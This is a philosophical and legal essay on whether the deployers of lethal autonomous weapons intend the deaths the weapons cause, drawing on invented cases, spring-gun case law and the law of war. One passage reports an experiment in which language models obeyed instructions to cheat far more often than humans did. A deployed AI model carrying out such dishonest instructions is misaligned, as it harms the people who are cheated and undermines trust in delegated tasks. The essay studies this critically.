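Swiatek, writing about lethal systems that identify people by biometric measurements such as facial features, thinks the general's position is worse than it looks. These systems match people probabilistically, typically by scoring how well a sensor reading fits a stored template and counting any score above some threshold as a match. Any realistic threshold will match a few people who merely resemble the target. Swiatek infers that deliberately targeting noncombatants is a statistically necessary function of such a weapon. Even if the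 weapon deliberately kills fewer noncombatants than would otherwise die by accident, Swiatek argues, it may still violate an ideal of right intention that goes back to Augustine and influenced the codes of chivalry and the laws of war.

The inference from "statistically necessary" to "deliberate" is doubtful. An army that sets a threshold accepts a certain rate of error deliberately, but it doesn't follow that it makes the errors deliberately. If all 60 strikes happened to hit lawful targets, the general's plan would have succeeded completely. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, discuss an anti-malarial drug that makes some patients hallucinate. If it affects one patient in 1,000 and a million people take it, about 1,000 of them will almost certainly hallucinate. Yet nobody would say that the manufacturer deliberately makes people hallucinate.

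But Swiatek has a better case if matches are often wrong. Suppose a town of 1,000 people has 10 fighters, and the software recognises all of them but also mistakes 1 per cent of the other 990 people for fighters. It will produce 10 correct matches and about 10 false ones. A commander who lets the weapon attack every match can't assume that any particular person it attacks is a fighter. Her position is like that of a man who knows that one of two strangers has come to kill him, can't tell which, and shoots both. He wishes he could have spared the innocent one, but he still shot him on purpose. Similarly, the commander has decided to have people killed when each is about as likely to be a civilian as a fighter, and it would be evasive to call the civilian deaths malfunctions.

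Probabilistic matching doesn't by itself make the killing of noncombatants deliberate, but the killing can be deliberate if the deployer is prepared to attack people she has no good reason to think are combatants. There is probably no exact error rate at which it becomes deliberate. At 5 per cent, the general can honestly say that she means to attack combatants and will sometimes fail.

Simpson and Müller also accept that some errors are inevitable, but they treat them as a matter of risk, not intention. They say every engineered system has a *tolerance level*, the degree of reliability that morality or the law requires of it. A bridge should withstand ordinary floods, but building one to survive the worst flood in 300 years may be a waste of resources. If such a flood destroys the bridge, the deaths may be nobody's fault. They think the same could be true of an autonomous weapon that attacked,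 say, one noncombatant for every 100 combatants. The attack infringes the noncombatants' right not to be attacked, but if deploying the weapon was permissible, nobody has *violated* that right and nobody is to blame.

An obvious objection is that the weapons protect one side's soldiers by endangering the other side's civilians. Simpson and Müller illustrate this with an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so we expect 40 deaths. Halving everyone's risk would reduce the expected deaths to 20. Lowering the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people and raising it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million would reduce them to 11. The second policy saves more lives, but the million people it makes less safe for the benefit of the others could reasonably reject it.

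Simpson and Müller reply that civilians in a war zone are already at risk of unjust death from human soldiers. If a force with autonomous weapons puts them at less risk than an all-human force would, the civilians benefit too, even though the soldiers benefit more. Simpson and Müller compare the weapons to a dam above a valley that used to flood. The dam might burst, which is a new danger to the villagers, but they are safer overall. Simpson and Müller require the risk to civilians to be both lower than it would be from an all-human force and as low as is technologically feasible. They expected weapons to meet these conditions most easily in places with few civilians, or against armoured vehicles and artillery, which have distinctive shapes and heat signatures. The howitzer attack is therefore the sort of case they have in mind, and they think an error like the lorry driver's death could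 be blameless.

This account of inevitable errors is more convincing than Swiatek's, but it depends on comparing the munitions with human soldiers. If an army would have sent soldiers anyway, the lorry driver was probably safer with the munitions, provided they are more accurate. If the government went to war only because it could do so without risking its own troops, he would have faced only the ordinary dangers of driving a lorry without the munitions. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that autonomous weapons might make wars too likely, and say that their two conditions are necessary but may not be sufficient.

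### When the deployer does not want anyone to die

So far we have supposed that the commander meant the howitzer crews to die. But soldiers often say that they want to stop the enemy from fighting, and would be just as happy to see him surrender. Aquinas thought that a private person defending himself may not intend to kill his attacker, but made an exception for soldiers acting for the common good. Some later Catholic philosophers, including Germain Grisez and John Finnis, have denied that soldiers need the exception. They think a soldier can and should intend only to incapacitate the enemy, and accept his death as a side effect.

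The laws of war lend this view some support, since they forbid attacks on soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. If the point were to kill enemy soldiers, it would be odd to spare these ones. The view also passes the rough test for side effects, because the commander's plan would still have worked if the gunner had survived the explosion but could never operate a gun again.

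But the same is true of nearly every killing in war, including the sniper's. If a sniper shoots an officer through the heart and says that he only intended to incapacitate him, we can give him Foot's answer to the cave explorers. He had no lesser injury in mind that would have put the officer out of action, and shooting him through the heart was killing him. Similarly, if the commander wanted to make the crews unable to fight and chose to do so by detonating explosives on top of them, their deaths are too close to her means to count as a side effect. On Quinn's approach, too, she meant to do something to the crews because it would serve her purpose.

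She has a better case if she only wanted the *guns* out of action. Her plan then doesn't require doing anything to the crews, and wrecking a gun isn't the same as killing the people inside it, even if it is certain to kill them. If physical certainty were enough to make a death intended, she would also have intended the death of anyone else she knew to be in the vehicle, such as a prisoner the crew had taken along. That seems wrong, although she would need a very good reason to go ahead. So if she only wanted the guns out of action, the crews' deaths were foreseen side effects and fall outside the deployment argument.

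We can check whether the commander wanted only the guns destroyed by asking what she would have done in different circumstances. Suppose she could have destroyed the howitzers just as easily at noon, when the crews were eating in a farmhouse 300 metres away. If she would have preferred noon or not cared, she wanted only the guns. If she would have waited until the crews had climbed back in, she wanted to kill the men as well. Many commanders have probably never asked themselves this, and some may want the guns destroyed while regarding the loss of trained crews as a bonus. A bonus that plays no part in the plan isn't intended either.

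Wood, in *The Problem with Killer Robots*, argues that autonomous weapons needn't be lethal. He grants, for the sake of argument, their advocates' claims that they aim better than people, process information faster, and can move closer to a target because nobody has to protect them. A frightened soldier may have to shoot to kill, but a machine with these abilities could disable an enemy at no risk to anyone on its own side. Wood concludes that building it to kill would break the rule against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering.

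Wood's argument is about what is permissible, but it also bears on intention. Suppose an army can buy the same armed robot with either bullets or a disabling charge that works just as well. If a commander chooses the bullets, she can hardly claim that she only wanted to incapacitate people. The argument has less force for weapons like the loitering munitions, because there may be no non-lethal way to stop an armoured gun with three or four people inside. If an autonomous weapon built to disable stopped a patrol boat by jamming its propeller, a sailor might still fall overboard and drown. Nobody would have intended his death, even though someone had intentionally deployed the weapon against his boat.

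Deterrence is harder to classify. A soldier may switch on a sentry gun without wanting anyone to die, hoping that the sight of it will keep everyone away. He can still intend the gun to kill anyone who ignores the warning, because people can intend to do something in circumstances they hope won't arise, as the hijacker in the American carjacking case presumably did. If the soldier has this conditional intention and the gun kills someone who crosses the fence, he has killed that person intentionally, at least in the modest sense.

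It would be different if the soldier had loaded the gun only to make the threat believable, and planned to switch it off as soon as he saw anyone approach. If he falls asleep and the gun kills someone, he has been very reckless, but he hasn't done what he intended. And if he thought the gun was in a mode that only sounds an alarm, he didn't even intend to run the risk. Someone on the other side of the fence couldn't tell these soldiers apart, because their guns look alike and do the same thing when someone crosses.

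The deployment argument therefore covers fewer of the deaths in the howitzer attack than it first seems to. It covers the four crews if the commander wanted them dead or unable to fight, but not if she wanted only the guns destroyed. In either case, it doesn't cover the lorry driver or the passer-by. It also doesn't cover most of the people whom the general's 60 strikes can be expected to kill by mistake. Anyone defending the use of the weapons in the cases the argument doesn't cover has to show that the risk to these people was justified, and it doesn't help to point out that a human decided to deploy the weapons.

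## Is there always someone who has the intention?

The howitzer case suits the deployment argument because one commander knew what her munitions would do, wanted them to do it, and was still alive and had not changed her mind when they struck within two hours. The argument covers autonomous weapons in general only if there is always someone in her position. There may be no such person if a weapon stays active for months, if the deployer barely understands it, or if an army splits the commander's job among several people.

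### The time of a killing

Suppose A shoots B in a duel at dawn, and B dies of the wound at dusk. Judith Jarvis Thomson's "The Time of a Killing" (1971) made the problem of when A killed B well known. Answering "at dawn" suggests that B died then, while answering "at dusk" suggests that A did something then, although A may have been dead for hours. Thomson held that there is no short and fully satisfactory answer.

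In a passage that appears in Futility Closet's *Long Distance* (2012), Davidson imagines poisoning a spaceship's water tank before it leaves earth. The traveller drinks the water on reaching Mars and dies. Davidson accepts the odd conclusion that, if killing him is the same event as pouring the poison, "I have killed the traveller long before he dies". Bennett's *Shooting, Killing, and Dying* (1973) avoids this conclusion. When A shoots B at dawn and B dies at dusk, Bennett says, A has done only one thing to B, a shooting that became a killing when B died. Similarly, a woman gave birth to the composer of *Parsifal* in 1813, but her act did not fit that description until he composed it, around 1880. Bennett thinks legal practice supports him, since prosecutors can charge A with assault and change the charge to homicide once B dies.

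On both views, the killer has nothing left to do after the shot, so it is enough if he has the intention when he fires. The same is true of a man who posts a bomb to his business partner on Monday and dies of a heart attack on Tuesday. The bomb kills the partner when he opens the parcel on Wednesday. By then, nobody intends the partner's death, but the man who posted the bomb killed him intentionally.

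Suppose the howitzer commander had used munitions that could wait on the ground for six months, and she died in the third week. If one of them killed a crew in the twentieth week, she would have killed that crew intentionally, at least in the modest sense. Nobody would still have the intention by then, but the deployment argument requires only that somebody had it earlier.

An army would replace her. If her successor knows about the munitions and leaves them in place because he also wants the crews dead, he shares the intention. If he never reads the file, he may be negligent, but the intention is still only hers.

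### What can change in six months

In the duel, the bullet is already in B by noon, and the parcel has the partner's name on it. The waiting munitions have yet to find anyone, and the war can change around them. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each week of something happening that would make the commander no longer want the strikes, such as a ceasefire. The chance that nothing like this has happened after 26 weeks is:

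0.98²⁶ ≈ 0.59

After 35 weeks, it is more likely than not that something has. At the same rate, the risk during a two-hour search is about 1 in 4,000.

Suppose a ceasefire begins in week 10 and a munition kills a crew in week 20. The commander's intention had unstated conditions of the kind Ferrero describes, and one was that no ceasefire was in force. If we had asked her at launch whether the strikes should continue through a ceasefire, she would have said no. The crew fit the target profile, but her intention didn't cover killing them during a ceasefire, so she didn't kill them intentionally. She may well be to blame for using munitions that she couldn't switch off.

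A change of heart is different. Suppose the war goes as she expected, but in week 10 she sees photographs of a burnt howitzer and its crew and can't bear to kill any more. She tries to recall the munitions, but the radio link fails, and another crew dies in week 20. She is like a bomber who repents on Tuesday but can't reach his partner by phone. He has still killed his partner intentionally, although he wishes he hadn't, and she has still killed the second crew intentionally.

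Some cases are harder to classify. She might learn in week 10 that the enemy has begun using sixteen-year-olds as gunners. If she had never considered this possibility and would have hesitated if asked about it at launch, there may be no fact about whether her original intention covered them.

### O'Connell and MacIntosh on reconsidering

Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor, wants a human to decide near the time of the killing. According to MacIntosh, O'Connell argues in a 2014 chapter that this is the last chance to reconsider, and that an army that has no human decide at that point arguably abdicates moral and legal responsibility. MacIntosh compares it to the final phone call to a governor who could stay an execution. If armies followed O'Connell's rule, someone would have the intention when the crew died, and it could be about that particular crew.

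MacIntosh replies that it can be a mistake even to revisit the decision, let alone reverse it. A deployer may expect to think most clearly at launch, before the confusion of battle sets in. Or she may need to see an attack through for its long-term effects. His example is the traditional rationale for bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which he notes many people dispute. If the bombing would save more lives than it took, nobody should have radioed the planes to turn back. He adds that an enemy might hack a weapon that its owner can recall by radio.

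He also points out that nobody can stop a bullet just before impact and reconsider, so a rule that required reconsideration at that point would forbid guns. This is a weak objection to O'Connell, whose title calls only for "near-time" decisions. A soldier who fires a rifle has made such a decision, unlike a commander whose munitions have been waiting for 20 weeks.

MacIntosh accepts that changed facts can require a recall. If the deployer discovers that many more people will die than she predicted, she should think again. But if she knew at launch that compassion would tempt her to call the weapon off, he thinks she shouldn't reconsider for that reason, because she has already taken it into account. This is close to the difference between the ceasefire and the photographs. Facts that should make a deployer recall a weapon are often ones her original intention didn't allow for, but not always.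 A callous deployer who wouldn't have cared about a higher death toll should recall the weapon too, even though the extra deaths fit her plan.

MacIntosh describes the philosopher Martha Nussbaum as thinking that we can learn something morally new when we are about to act. Someone who has decided that justice requires a killing may find, when she has to do it, that any death is more horrible than she had thought. MacIntosh answers that some people already know this horror, and that others can learn it afterwards by visiting the scene or talking to relatives. But learning it afterwards would be too late to spare the people already killed.

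His most extreme example is the doomsday machine, which retaliates automatically and which nobody can recall. A leader might build one because she knows she couldn't bring herself to retaliate once deterrence had failed. MacIntosh suggests that it can be rational to arrange for something that it would be irrational to do oneself. The leader has a conditional intention when she switches the machine on, so the reasoning about the posted bomb applies to her. But it would be strange to offer the victims her intention as reassurance, since she built the machine because she expected no human to go through with the retaliation.

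MacIntosh thinks the mistake with landmines is laying them without a plan to deactivate them, since anyone can predict that this will be necessary when the war ends. An expiry date would also help keep a weapon's strikes within what its deployer intended, whatever limits on time and area the law may impose.

### What the deployer has to know

Someone who presses an unlabelled button and happens to kill a howitzer crew has not carried out a plan to kill them, even if she wanted them dead. The commander in the howitzer case knew much more than she did, but did not know which guns the munitions would hit.

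Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, compares two archers in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), a paper about what people need to know before they use such weapons. The expert archer senses the changing wind and fires during a lull. The novice may want to hit the bullseye just as much but fires rashly and can't guide the arrow there. Devitt borrows the philosopher Ernest Sosa's term "apt" for a shot that is accurate because of the archer's skill. If a gust pushes a skilled archer's arrow into the bullseye, the shot is accurate but not apt.

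Devitt then imagines an arrow with stabilisers that correct its flight. No human controls it in the air, she says, but it still acts in line with human intent. The archer has chosen the target, however, so the arrow is more like a guided missile than a loitering munition. A commander who lets the munition find the target has to show her skill in matching the weapon to the place. Devitt says that meaningful human control, the standard that many governments and campaigners invoke, requires operators to know that a weapon is reliable and that it suits its surroundings. A commander might know that her munitions recognised howitzers almost perfectly in desert trials but not know how they perform in a pine forest.

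Devitt also discusses Robert Nozick's view that a belief counts as knowledge only if it tracks the truth, which partly means that the person wouldn't hold it if it were false. This condition is hard to meet for anyone who leaves a weapon active for months. A commander who saw in week 1 that a valley was empty of civilians would still believe it was empty in week 12 if farmers had returned. On Nozick's view, she therefore no longer knows that it is empty, even if no one has returned and her belief is true. The munitions may still kill the people she meant to kill, but that depends more on luck every week.

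*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that commanders prepare an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. The commander would first work through possible missions in simulation with lawyers and technical experts. The simulations would slow down very fast operations, such as cyber defence, and speed up very slow ones, such as months of undersea surveillance, so that people could follow each decision. The commander would then sign the directive, which would set out the weapon's capabilities, the missions and conditions covered, her goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what.

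A directive like this would be good evidence of what the deployer intended. But Devitt acknowledges much evidence that advance directives in medicine fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and real situations are hard to foresee. She replies that people can restrict what an autonomous system does, and that the system will keep to the agreement. Her second point is weaker than her first, because the medical directives failed largely when circumstances changed, and a machine that keeps to an outdated directive has the same problem.

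To have the intention, the deployer must know what sort of thing the weapon will strike, roughly where and for how long, and that most of what it strikes there will be what she wants to hit. If she knows only that it "deals with threats", her plan is so vague that it is hard to say which deaths would fulfil it. She doesn't need to understand the software, just as a rifleman doesn't need to understand ballistics.

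### "Deny this road"

In another invented case, several people share the howitzer commander's job. An engineer writes a target profile for lorries of more than five tonnes and never learns where it is used. Two years later, a commander tells her staff to "deny this road" to enemy supplies. She leaves the method to them, and they could do it by blowing up a bridge. A planner picks a six-kilometre stretch of the road and a munition that will wreck any lorry it finds there. He knows that lorries have drivers, but he would be just as pleased if the drivers escaped unharmed. An operator presses start because she has been ordered to. Four days later, the munition destroys a lorry and kills the driver.

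Nothing malfunctioned, and the lorry was the kind of target the planner had in mind. But all four people would have been just as satisfied if the lorry had been empty. The planner and the operator foresaw that drivers might die, the commander could easily have found this out, and the engineer was only trying to recognise lorries. None of them intended a death. The premise that the deployer activates the weapon in order to kill adversaries is therefore false. Several of them may still share responsibility for the death, but combining their intentions doesn't produce an intention to kill.

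Perhaps the army has the intention. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that organisations can be agents in their own right. On their account, an agent represents how things are, has goals, and acts on its representations to achieve its goals. An organisation can do this through its procedures, and its attitudes can differ from its members'.

To see how, suppose three officers have to decide whether the munitions should aim at lorries' cabs, in order to kill the drivers, or at the engines. Their rules say to aim at the cabs if drivers are scarcer than lorries, if the drivers are lawful targets, and if the munitions are accurate enough. The officers vote on each condition:

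| | Drivers scarce? | Lawful targets? | Accurate enough? | Own view: aim at cabs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Officer B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Officer C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each condition passes by two votes to one, so under the rules the army adopts the goal of killing drivers, although all three officers think it shouldn't.

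Someone then has to change the profile so that the munitions aim at cabs, and that person will presumably mean to kill the drivers. But we can imagine an army in which nobody means to kill them. One clerk records each dead driver as a success. Another ranks the hours of the day by number of successes, and the planner runs the munitions in the top-ranked hours without asking what the ranking measures. The attacks gradually shift from times when the lorries are parked and empty to times when there are drivers in them. The army is adjusting its behaviour so that more drivers die, which looks very much like having their deaths as a goal. A sceptic will object that this kind of adjustment isn't enough for having a goal, since a thermostat adjusts its behaviour too.

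Even if List and Pettit are right about such an army, their view doesn't support the original deployment argument, which was that a human being intended the killing. An army isn't a human being, so critics who object that no person meant the driver to die would still be correct.

Devitt considers whether a team should hold responsibility collectively, but argues that in war it is critical to tie actions to specific people. She suggests that, as a general rule, the higher commander should understand the directive for each autonomous capability and accept ultimate responsibility for its use. An army can assign responsibility this way, but having a commander sign a form doesn't give her an intention. She could, however, learn from the directive that "deny this road" has come to mean wrecking lorries with drivers in them, and would then have to decide whether she wants that.

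### Goals and rules

It matters how people give machines their instructions, because a goal like "deny this road" may let them avoid specifying something they would be reluctant to order. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, a paper in *Nature*, tested something similar with dice. In their first study, 597 Americans had to report the results of ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could make money by lying. One group reported the results themselves. The others delegated the reporting to a simple computer program, and the researchers varied how they instructed it:

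| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| They gave the program a rule for each number | about 75% |
| They chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, participants in the delegation groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because people don't have to tell the machine, or themselves, exactly how to cheat.

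The comparison isn't perfect, since anyone who set the dial even one notch away from accuracy counted as dishonest. But the main results held when the researchers looked at the reported numbers instead, and when they relabelled the dial. In a further study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and the researchers found no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans to. So the kind of instruction seems to matter more than whether a machine is used. However, across this study and another about tax evasion, humans obeyed about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, while four language models released in 2023 and 2024 obeyed about 60 to 95 per cent.

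These experiments tested dishonesty over small sums, not killing. The percentages may not be similar for commanders, who have training, legal duties and far more at stake. The experiments also measured what people told the machine to do, not what they intended. Someone who turned the dial to "maximize profit" may have fully intended the program to lie, or may have avoided thinking about how it would make the money.

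The same uncertainty would arise about a commander who orders her staff to "deny this road" but would refuse to sign an order to kill the drivers. She may want them dead and prefer not to say so, or she may never have asked herself what would happen to them. To find out which, an army could make her approve the target profile itself, with a line stating whether the vehicles have people in them.

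## What must the deployer have decided under the law?

A commander who signs a target profile that states the vehicles are occupied has at least decided that people of a certain kind may die. That decision may or may not be enough under the law. English and American judges dealt with a similar problem long before loitering munitions existed, in cases about spring guns, which are firearms rigged to fire when an intruder touches a wire or opens a door.

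### Spring guns

Holbrook grew valuable tulips in a walled garden near Bristol. After thieves took some of his flowers, he set a spring gun in the garden and put up no warning. In 1825 a neighbour's peahen strayed in, and a 19-year-old named Bird climbed the wall in daylight to fetch it. The gun wounded him badly in the leg. In *Bird v Holbrook* (1828), the judges held Holbrook liable. Burrough, one of the judges, reasoned that nobody may do indirectly what he is forbidden to do directly. Holbrook couldn't lawfully have shot Bird himself for chasing a peahen, so he couldn't lawfully set a gun to shoot him.

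Holbrook wanted to hurt thieves, and Bird wasn't one. The judges didn't need to find that he meant to hurt Bird in particular.

In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), a Californian who had had some tools stolen found signs that someone had tried to force his garage. He mounted a loaded pistol inside, aimed it at the doors, and wired it to one of them. Two days later, while he was out, two unarmed boys aged 15 and 16 broke the lock. When the older boy pulled the door open, the pistol fired and hit him in the face. The state's supreme court upheld Ceballos's conviction for assault with a deadly weapon. It observed that an owner who is present may realise he doesn't need deadly force, but that deadly mechanical devices are "without mercy or discretion". They endanger children, firefighters and police officers as well as burglars.

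Ceballos had relied on a rule in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs. Under this rule, someone who protects property with a deadly device isn't liable if the intruder was *in fact* a person he could lawfully have shot had he been there. An owner who shoots an intruder himself may have a defence if he reasonably but wrongly believed that the intruder was about to kill him, but an owner who sets a trap has no belief about the intruder, so his defence depends on whether he could lawfully have shot the person who actually set it off.

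Suppose two neighbours rig identical guns. One gun shoots an armed man who has come to murder the family, and the other shoots a firefighter. Under the Restatement's rule, only the neighbour whose gun shot the firefighter is liable, although both made the same decision. The California court declined to use the rule in criminal cases partly because guilt would then depend on luck. It added that Ceballos would have lost even under the rule, since he couldn't lawfully have shot two unarmed boys breaking into an empty house.

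These cases support the tool premise of the deployment argument, because the judges treated the shot as the act of the man who set the gun. But under both the Restatement's rule and the California judgment, setting a gun does not count as a judgment about the person it shoots. The Restatement's rule depends on the facts about the victim rather than the owner's decision, and the California court condemned the device because nobody was there to make such a judgment.

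### What counts as an attack

A soldier in war needs much less justification than a householder. He may attack enemy soldiers who have done nothing to threaten him, unless they have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight. In return, the law of war requires someone to check what is about to be attacked.

The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has never ratified it, but Sari notes that the duty to verify targets also binds states as customary law. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Under Article 57, the people who plan or decide on an attack must take every feasible step to check that its objectives are military. They must also try to minimise harm to civilians, refrain from attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack if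 the target turns out not to be military.

A soldier with a rifle attacks almost as soon as he decides to, but an autonomous weapon may strike hours or months after the decision to use it, and lawyers disagree about when the attack starts. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025, updated 2026), each time the weapon selects and strikes something is a separate attack, but all of these attacks began when a human activated the weapon. On this view, the howitzer commander carried out five attacks, four on guns and one on a lorry, and all five began at the launch. Nobody could have counted them until the two hours were up, much as the shooting at dawn in Bennett's example doesn't become a killing until the victim dies at dusk.

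The ICRC dates the attack this way because it thinks only humans can make the assessments the law requires. No human takes part in selecting or striking the target after activation, so the attack must begin while a human can still assess it.

This helps the deployment argument in one respect. The ICRC, which wants much tighter rules for these weapons, says that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, even though some proponents talk of machines "deciding". But it says in the same paper that users don't choose, and probably won't know, which person or object will trigger a strike. These statements are consistent, because the commander decided to attack howitzers without choosing the gun by the orchard.

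### Sari on selecting and verifying

Sari's working paper examines what armies mean by selecting a target. In NATO doctrine, many people gradually narrow the choice. The alliance's governing council approves the kinds of target that planners may consider. Intelligence staff find candidates and build a file on each, others check the quality of the intelligence, and a validation review covers whether attacking the candidate would be lawful. Targets that pass go on a list, and the commander approves a shorter list in order of priority. Just before the strike, the attacker must identify the thing in front of them as the target on the list. If a target appears unexpectedly, the army follows much the same steps more quickly.

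An autonomous weapon takes over only the last part of this process. This is the best legal support for the idea that the deployer helps select targets, but she does so only by deciding on categories, areas and thresholds.

The duty to verify targets also involves several steps, which Sari lists as gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target falls into a legal category that may be attacked, and what he calls individuation. Individuation means confirming that the object about to be struck is the one considered in the earlier steps. He bases this last step partly on the wording of Article 57, which requires people to verify "the objectives to be attacked" and not a class of objectives. He points out that someone can know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object a sensor has just detected is a rocket launcher or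 a lorry.

International appeal judges took a similar approach in the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo. They required a case-by-case distinction between civilians and combatants, rather than treating attacks as lawful because of the character of the zones where they took place.

One of Sari's two detailed examples imagines a weapon searching an area for air-defence systems and self-propelled artillery whose positions nobody knows at launch. It is nearly the howitzer case. Applied to the commander's munitions, his analysis gives this division:

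| Part of the duty | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Staff learn that howitzers are in the area | Sensors record a vehicle's shape and heat |
| Assessing reliability | Staff check their sources and decide how close a match must be | Software scores the match |
| Legal category | The commander and her lawyers conclude that howitzers are military objectives | Nothing, unless the software changes its own profile |
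| Individuation | Nothing, because nobody has found a vehicle yet | The munition settles on the gun by the orchard |

Because of the last row, Sari concludes that nobody can fully fulfil the duty when activating an autonomous weapon. The commander can't classify a vehicle that no one has found yet. Sari thinks the duty stays in force after the launch, and the machine carries out some of what the duty requires.

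How well the machine does so depends on what it detects. Sari's other example is the Harpy, which looks for the emissions of hostile radars. Something counts as a hostile radar because it emits such a signal, so a weapon that detects the signal is unlikely to misidentify its source. A weapon that has learned what howitzers look like relies on features that howitzers usually have, but a lorry with a pole under its tarpaulin can have them too.

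If the commander had sent six soldiers with rockets, the soldiers would have taken the missing step. Under a British manual that Sari quotes, anyone from a commander-in-chief to a single soldier opening fire on their own initiative can have a duty to take precautions, if they have any discretion in how the attack is carried out. With autonomous munitions, no human has that discretion after launch.

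### Can the deployer finish the job before launch?

The ICRC accepts that the user can't identify the particular target in advance. Instead, it says that before activating the weapon, she must make sure that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful, whatever triggers them, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. She must also allow for any relevant changes she could reasonably foresee.

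In the notation we used for the commander's intentions, the ICRC wants her to establish:

- ∀x (x is a lawful target IF x could trigger a strike in this area during this time)

If that is true, whatever the munition hits is a lawful target, even though she has never heard of that particular target. In some places she could establish that it is true. Suppose the howitzers were on a fenced desert range with no other vehicles, and the munitions could search for only twenty minutes. She could check the range, see that everything there that might match the profile was an enemy gun, and launch. Individuation would then add very little, because mistaking one vehicle for another could not lead to an unlawful strike on a vehicle.

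In the actual case there were 992 other vehicles in the area, and at least one looked enough like a howitzer to fool the software. She couldn't establish the premise, so the lawfulness of each strike depended on a check that only the munition could make. The ICRC would conclude that she shouldn't have launched, and Sari that the munition had to be good enough to do its share of the verification.

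Sari also challenges the ICRC's claim that humans can't delegate legal determinations to machines. If the legal assessment has to cover the individual target, and only a human may make it, then no autonomous weapon could be used lawfully. But the ICRC wants to ban only some autonomous weapons, so Sari thinks it has to give up the claim. He finds nothing in Article 57 that requires humans to do the verification themselves, although they must ensure that it gets done.

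His objection succeeds against the most general form of the claim. But the ICRC can keep most of what it wants by treating the limits on time, area and type of target as conditions for a reliable general assessment, as its paper does. The ICRC proposes to confine the weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and to situations with no civilians present. The howitzers would meet the first condition but perhaps not the second.

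The attack on the supply road would fail the first. A lorry that carries enemy supplies is a military objective only because of how the enemy is using it. The ICRC gives the example of a requisitioned civilian vehicle, which is a military objective only while it is taking soldiers to the front. A planner who activates a munition against every lorry of more than five tonnes can't know what the lorry it finds four days later will be carrying.

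### The people near the target

Before attacking, the commander also had to consider whether the expected harm to civilians, such as the passer-by, would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Because the area was mostly farmland, she could estimate that few people would be near a gun, but not how many would be near the one the weapon attacked. Sari argues that the rule about excessive harm doesn't even apply until the weapon has chosen a specific target.

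He sees three ways for her to comply. The munition could send its sensor data back so that a person could judge each strike, which would slow the attack down. It could make the judgment itself, but nearly everyone thinks current systems can't do that. Or engineers could program it to break off whenever it detects a civilian nearby. This restriction would require less advanced technology, but it would make the weapon less useful, and the enemy could defeat it by parking next to a farmhouse. This restriction would have saved the passer-by if the munition's sensors had detected him.

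The ICRC's version of the rule requires the deployer to make the whole judgment before launch. Like the other version, it requires her to consider the worst that could plausibly happen anywhere in the area. That would rule out most uses in a city. Under both versions, accepting some general level of risk isn't enough if she had no sensible basis for estimating it.

### Wood's comparison with other weapons

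Wood argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) that critics hold autonomous weapons to a standard the law doesn't impose on any weapon. The principle of distinction requires fighters to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones and attack only the former. Wood argues that it mainly regulates what people do with weapons, not the weapons themselves. When regular armies fight each other, distinguishing often only requires recognising an object as a tank or a jet, which machines can do.

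He makes a similar point about wounded soldiers, whom nobody may attack if they should be recognised as unable to defend themselves. The law doesn't expect pilots or artillerymen, who can't see or hear the men they are attacking, to recognise the wounded as reliably as an infantryman clearing a trench, and nobody thinks this makes artillery illegal. Under a principle from a war crimes trial after the Second World War, courts judge people on the information reasonably available to them at the time.

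This is a fair reply to anyone who claims that the deployer must have judged each victim individually, since the law has never required that of gunners. But it doesn't follow that she may choose a weapon that keeps her ignorant. The ICRC says that using an autonomous weapon can't excuse a failure to take precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. If she also had drones with cameras, and operators who could look at each vehicle before striking, she would need a reason for not using them. Wood largely agrees, since he counts the availability of a less harmful weapon among the factors that determine whether an attack is lawful.

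Wood and the ICRC disagree more sharply about errors that the deployer can foresee. Wood imagines anti-tank weapons used in an area with heavy construction vehicles, some of which the weapons may attack by mistake. He says this might be unlawful, but could be lawful if destroying the enemy's armour were vital, the weapon were the most discriminating one available, and the risk to civilians did not outweigh the advantage. The ICRC calls it an indiscriminate attack to send a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles "could reasonably be expected to trigger" strikes. The Protocol prohibits such attacks however great the advantage.

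Wood treats a strike on a digger as one more civilian cost to weigh. But the rule about excessive harm concerns people hurt *incidentally* in an attack on a military target, like the passer-by, whereas the weapon dives at the digger itself. Still, soldiers also misidentify vehicles, and armies could hardly fight if every foreseeable misidentification made an attack indiscriminate. The most sensible reading of the ICRC's phrase is that it covers only errors likely enough for a careful commander to plan around. On that reading, the lorry driver's death makes the howitzer attack unlawful only if she knew, or should have known, that her munitions were prone to confuse lorries with guns in this kind of terrain.

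The law doesn't set a single level of certainty either. Sari reports that a British manual gives a target the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial, that Norway's requires the target to be more likely than not lawful, and that France and Spain require reasonable certainty. A weapon that gets half its matches wrong, like the one searching for fighters in the town, would fail all of these standards except perhaps the British one.

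### Discretion and individual justification

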